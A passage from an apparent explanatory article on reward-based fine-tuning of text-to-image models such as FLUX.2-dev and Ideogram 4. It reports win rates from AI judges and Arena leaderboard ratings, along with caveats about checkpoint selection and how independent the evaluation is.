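| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

The checklist gives the largest improvement in three of the four columns. The detectors don't raise the overall win rate, but they change where the model wins. Clean lettering accounts for 9% of the wins with them and 3% without. This helps explain why averaging the two models works. Averaging two checkpoints from the run with detectors did less well, at 64.4% with the Arena model and 56.1% with PickScore.

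These percentages are slightly optimistic because the team chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts that the results are based on. The judges also disagree about preference-only training, with Gemini favouring the version trained on Arena's model and GPT-5.4 favouring the one trained on PickScore.

The same experiments also tested an older recipe, DiffusionNFT's published schedule, on FLUX.2-dev. The schedule combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval and text rendering in some stages. The resulting model won only 29% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 40% of those judged by GPT-5.4. So a combination of rewards that improved most scores on SD3.5-M made a stronger model worse, at least according to these judges.

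Live voting by people on the Arena leaderboard confirmed part of the improvement. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the first version and to 1,202 with the averaged model. On the usual Elo scale, the 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the base model, which is between the two AI judges' figures of 66% and 57%. The step from 1,190 to 1,202 is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 13 points, so the votes do not establish that the detectors and the averaging helped.

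Ban and colleagues also trained Ideogram 4, which was already the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard. With Gemini as the judge, the version trained only on preferences, using Arena's model, won 26.6% of comparisons with the base model, while the version with faithfulness and constraints won 55.3%. All the Ideogram runs needed an extra reward for lettering, because training damaged the lettering without it. In live voting, Ideogram 4's rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The best proprietary models in the same snapshot were rated around 1,260.

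Live voting is harder to exploit than a fixed scorer, but this test is not fully independent of the training. Arena supplied the votes behind the preference model, the prompts for training and the final ratings. The result shows that the models pleased the kind of users whose votes had shaped them, but other users may have different preferences. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, and no human checked the questions in the faithfulness checklist. Voters see only one picture from each model at a time, so a model's rating could rise a lot even if its images became less varied.
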